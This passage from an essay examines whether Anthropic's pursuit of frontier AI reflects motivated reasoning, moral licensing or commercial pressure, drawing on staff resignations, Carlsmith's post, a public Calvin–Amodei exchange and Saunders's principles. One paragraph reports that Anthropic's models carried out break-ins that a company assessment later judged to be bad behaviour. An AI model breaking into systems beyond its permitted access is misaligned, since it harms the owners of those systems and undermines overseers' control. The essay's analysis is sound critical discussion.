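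Zarkesh mostly describes motivated reasoning. The bias he reports, a reluctance to believe good news about rivals, matches that theory's distinctive prediction almost exactly. His letter gives much less support to moral licensing. A licensed person relaxes because she is sure of her own goodness, whereas the people in the letter are anxious to protect theirs, and they justify compromises by the good that a lead will do in future rather than by good they have already done. So a good self-image may well affect what happens at Anthropic, but mainly by making certain conclusions painful to accept.

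This kind of bias also needs a different remedy. Reminding staff that their record doesn't excuse new risks would help with moral licensing, but it wouldn't help someone who can't bear to think that a competitor has become trustworthy.

The letter is good evidence that one thoughtful employee reasoned this way, but weaker evidence about the company. Zarkesh recognised the bias only after he left, when he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Those conversations may have corrected his view or exposed him to a new set of shared biases. Someone who has just quit also has a reason to want to believe that quitting was right.

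Zarkesh's account leads to a prediction about current events. He called OpenAI's publication of its models' losses an olive branch, made with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and he expected Anthropic to find it hard to trust competitors or to support a pacing mechanism that would make it lose its position. He wrote that there would be "perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism", and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its commercial interests. Anthropic did publish its own losses, which counts against the bleaker version of his worry. Kaplan also gave reasonable arguments against using loss to set a limit, and Zarkesh himself calls loss a very rough indicator of how much harm a model can do. But either a biased or an unbiased lab could have made those arguments, so a better test of bias is whether Anthropic then backs some other limit that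 would bind it.

### Coxon's resignation and the people who stayed

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly, but he gave a different reason for each. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilization. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but were racing anyway because, as quoted by CTech, "they believe no one else will act responsibly".

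If Coxon is right about both labs, his comparison is a rough test of commercial pressure. In his account, both labs race, although Anthropic believes that only it can be trusted and the other lab mostly doesn't think this about itself. A lab therefore doesn't need the belief to race. The belief could still make Anthropic race harder than it otherwise would, or keep people there who would have left an ordinary company.

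The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it is under, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the future because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. More than two months later, Zarkesh gave a similar account of how Anthropic's staff see rivals.

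Coxon worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he saw less of it than Zarkesh did. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes a financial motive for criticising Anthropic unlikely, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team at Anthropic, responded in a personal capacity. He said that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This does not fit well with moral credentials, because people who saw their work as innocent would be unlikely to say in public that it could cause human extinction. Moral credits would fit better, because someone relying on them knows the act is wrong but feels she has earned the right to do it.

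None of these people reports feeling that way, but few people would admit to it, and some may not notice it in themselves. Testimony generally favours explanations that people are aware of and don't mind giving, such as competition and strategy. Zarkesh recognised the motivated reasoning only after three months away from the company, and licensing may be even harder to recognise.

Plenty of evidence for commercial pressure doesn't depend on anyone's introspection. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion. Karpf noted that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market while its chief executive asked for a slowdown. Amodei himself writes in his essay that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Executives at both companies have also suggested that safety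 and capability don't inherently conflict, because more capable models mostly follow users' intentions better. That may be true, but it is also a very convenient belief for a company, whether or not it has a safety brand.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in a letter quoted by Global News that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This sounds more like pressure than moral licensing, which should leave people feeling little conflict between their values and their actions. But it is only one sentence in a letter about many other things.

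Resignations can make a lab more willing to take risks even if nobody there changes their mind. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, divides the staff of AI companies into those who build the technology because they fear what would happen without them and those who build it because they love it. He expects the worried ones to leave. If 400 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are worried and half of those quit, the worried share falls from 40% to 25%. The lab will probably accept more risk afterwards, and an outsider might attribute this to licensing or motivated reasoning when the only cause was the change in staff.

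### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he had led research on the risks of AI, to help design the character and values of Anthropic's models. He explained the move in a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), and accepted most of what the company's critics say about the danger. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or contributing to that. He also thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

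He didn't think cures or economic growth could justify the risk of building superintelligence at present. He thought the only viable justification was that someone else might build it anyway. He added that people can make this argument badly, for instance by saying that others will build it and that they want to be part of the action themselves.

He argued in Anthropic's favour that frontier companies are well placed to do certain good things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. These things include researching frontier models, publishing demonstrations of alarming behaviour, supporting the right regulation and, as he put it, "freaking out at the right time". He judged that they outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He noted that this thought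 experiment can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

Carlsmith also argued that working at Anthropic could be right even if the company does more harm than good. To a first approximation, someone who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing. That is a good reason not to join a harmful one, but a particular job may have the opposite effect. He thought some safety researchers he knew were right to work at companies more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

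Carlsmith considered the reply that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so Anthropic should act as it wants everyone to act and stop. He answered that some current and potential competitors profess views suggesting they would keep racing whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's decision to stop would not show that they would stop too. He and Zarkesh differ most on this point. A year later, Zarkesh saw competitors coming to share Anthropic's concerns and thought Anthropic was slow to notice. If each accurately described the situation when he wrote, the facts behind Carlsmith's answer have come to support racing less.

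His post is the best evidence here that the strategy is sincere. He named the considerations that would change his mind, and he did not flatter the company. He said Anthropic should perhaps at some point drop out of the race alone, and he wished he were more confident it would do so "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum". He was also wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on the company doing good things at a crippling commercial cost.

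The post is limited evidence because Carlsmith was explaining his own decision to take a job, and he wrote it before he started. He had no say in Anthropic's earlier choices about racing. Someone who has listed the dangers honestly may also feel freer to go ahead, which would itself be a kind of moral licensing. Nobody has shown that this happens at Anthropic, but the post's candour doesn't rule it out.

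In the comments under the post, one reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity when his work might show that a model was unsafe to release. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now and perhaps give them up later, and he admitted that his reasons included his own freedom and family as well as the money he could donate. Another Anthropic employee thought equity affected their own judgement very little compared with their social circle, a stable high-status job and the appeal of having inside knowledge. A reader replied that not noticing an influence isn't good evidence of being free from it.

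If that employee is right, taking away everyone's shares would leave most of the bias in place. The bias would matter most when the evidence is unclear. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said in an interview that he would stop development if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether it wanted to, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, which he called an inherently difficult political judgement. This rule is sensible, but it leaves the hardest cases to the kind of judgement that motivated reasoning distorts most easily.

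### Two lists of nine

The most direct public argument about Anthropic's character came in October 2026, after its draft federal bill leaked. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the company's defence of the bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's list of nine things Anthropic had done and summarised Amodei's answers.

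| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business and predates the call for a slowdown |
| A scaling policy without the promise to pause; a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally | The company needed the flexibility |
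| A letter to Congress that blamed its models' break-ins on a configuration mistake; the remark about second place; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei called the chips and computing ordinary business, in effect offering commercial pressure as the explanation, since a company without the safety brand would do the same. The figures are consistent with that. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third of it estimated to serve customers. A company would invest this way if it expected the best model to win the market, or if it expected the leader to have the most influence over safety.

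The letter to Congress is a better test of motivated reasoning. Anthropic told legislators that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the configuration mistake "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This was the most comfortable reading of ambiguous evidence about its own models. The company later walked the letter back, and its published assessment found that the models had behaved badly. Its first reading erred in its own favor, but the public correction shows that its judgment isn't completely controlled by its wishes.

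Amodei replied with nine acts of his own from the past year, which he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer:

- helping to pass California's frontier AI law when regulation was unpopular, and arguing for a stronger version
- biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic
- delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models
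- his June essay calling for binding rules
- a dispute with the American defence department
- support for export controls on chips
- refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He wrote that these acts "far outweigh the list you've made". Mowshowitz agreed that they came at substantial cost, but thought Anthropic had to do several of them for other legitimate reasons.

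A list like this can be good evidence of character. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Calvin was asking what Anthropic even is, and a company's sacrifices can help answer that. For example, an outsider might think a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful lab would make a certain kind of sacrifice 60% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. After three independent sacrifices, the odds that the lab is careful are 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if a careless lab would have made them 50% of the time for other reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits or hurting Chinese rivals, the same three acts raise the probability only to about 63%. The evidence is therefore only as strong as the case that Anthropic had no other reason to act, and it may be weaker still because both men chose which acts to list.

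The same list could be used to estimate Anthropic's total effect on the world. Adding up good and bad is legitimate for that purpose, but commercial cost is the wrong measure, because publishing a research method that costs nothing to release might do more for safety than giving up a billion dollars.

The list also has the form of a moral credit account in which good deeds outweigh bad ones. Used this way, it would excuse things it has no bearing on. Delaying Mythos is some reason to think that Amodei means well by a federal bill, but it doesn't strengthen a weak bill or reduce the risk from $500 billion of computing. "Outweigh" can describe evidence, effects or credit, and readers can easily confuse the three. Amodei may have meant only evidence and effects. He accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes and took responsibility for them, which he wouldn't have needed to do if he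 thought the good deeds made up for them.

Writing such a list after the event doesn't show that the good deeds made the risky ones easier to choose. To show that, we would need to know whether Anthropic took more risks just after its sacrifices than it otherwise would have. The order of events isn't enough, because if nine good acts and nine risky ones fell in random order, a risky act would directly follow a good one 4.5 times on average (17 neighbouring pairs, each with a 9/18 × 9/17 chance). A critic looking for licensing would therefore find several apparent examples even if none had occurred.

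Rotella and colleagues concluded that licensing depends mainly on an audience. If they are right, the list's effect on the public may matter more than its effect on Amodei. His reply had more than 800,000 views by the time Constantin reported on it. But the list's effect on the public could license risk only if readers became more forgiving and Anthropic counted on that. Calvin, at least, knew about much of this record and criticised the company anyway.

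### Saunders's guards against self-deception

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years. In 2024, after resigning, he proposed eight principles for people building AGI in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wanted the principles to help even if the person following them was biased, misinformed or manipulated. He defined racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for others because it helps you win and you think it is better for the world that you win. This definition covers the good-actor rationale even when a lab's speed has no effect on its rivals.

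| Principle | What it would detect |
|---|---|
| Seek the broadest legitimate authority for risky decisions | Everyone who approved a risk had money, power or years of work at stake |
| Impose serious risks only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit | The lab examined the benefits more generously than the dangers |
| Have an exit strategy | The conditions for stopping are missing, or move as they come near |
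| Keep accurate intelligence about the race | The lab is racing its "own shadow", meaning a rival that isn't close or is only copying it |
| Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing | The lab's opinion of a rival is out of date |
| Seriously try alternatives to racing | Nobody has tested the belief that rivals won't cooperate |
| Don't give power to people nobody can hold accountable | Safety depends on the leaders' good character |
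| Notice when you can't uphold your principles | An employee has lost influence or information and stayed on regardless |

Most of these would catch motivated reasoning. Accurate intelligence and an up-to-date view of rivals would directly address the paranoia that Coxon described. The exit strategy tests whether a lab's strategy is sincere, because Saunders would have labs commit in writing to stop racing if they gain a big enough lead or their adversaries change. In his view, a lab that stopped could keep its staff working on products and on making models more reliable without making them more capable. The accountability rule comes closest to dealing with licensing, since an outside body that can overrule a lab has no reason to share the lab's good opinion of itself.

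Saunders illustrated the need for outside authority with OpenAI's first draft of its Preparedness Framework. The draft described a "Critical" level of risk, at which a system could endanger humanity, but didn't say whether OpenAI would release such a system. When staff discussed this, a senior executive asked something to the effect of "couldn't I imagine" wanting to deploy one. Saunders gave OpenAI credit for then committing not to release systems at the highest levels without reducing the risk, though the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

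Saunders also criticised Anthropic. During the debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, the company successfully argued for removing a proposed state body to advise on frontier models. He thought a company that wanted governments to understand AI should have tried to improve that body instead. He thought Anthropic showed some good faith when it later accepted the amended bill, and he considered OpenAI's position much worse.

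Saunders's standard of evidence is demanding. He thought that benefits 1.1 times the harms wouldn't justify a serious risk to others, though benefits ten times the harms might. The lab in the earlier example, which cuts the risk from rivals by 13 points and adds 8 points of its own, has a ratio of about 1.6. It would have to stay out, even though total risk would then be 25% instead of 20%. Saunders defended his caution by saying he feared the harms of action more than those of inaction when failures can't be reversed. But a catastrophe caused by a rival can't be reversed either. His margin makes more sense as an allowance for error, because if the lab's own risk were twice its estimate, its entry would increase total risk.

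A lab could also appear to follow several of these principles without being constrained by them. The people who assess a rival's victory may be the same people who need it to look bad, and a company can rewrite its exit conditions, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Saunders wrote out his principles before he read Anthropic's position on the bill, so that he could see clearly where the two conflicted. That safeguard is harder to evade, and a lab could apply it to its competitors by publishing what each would have to do to earn the lab's trust, before any of them has done it.
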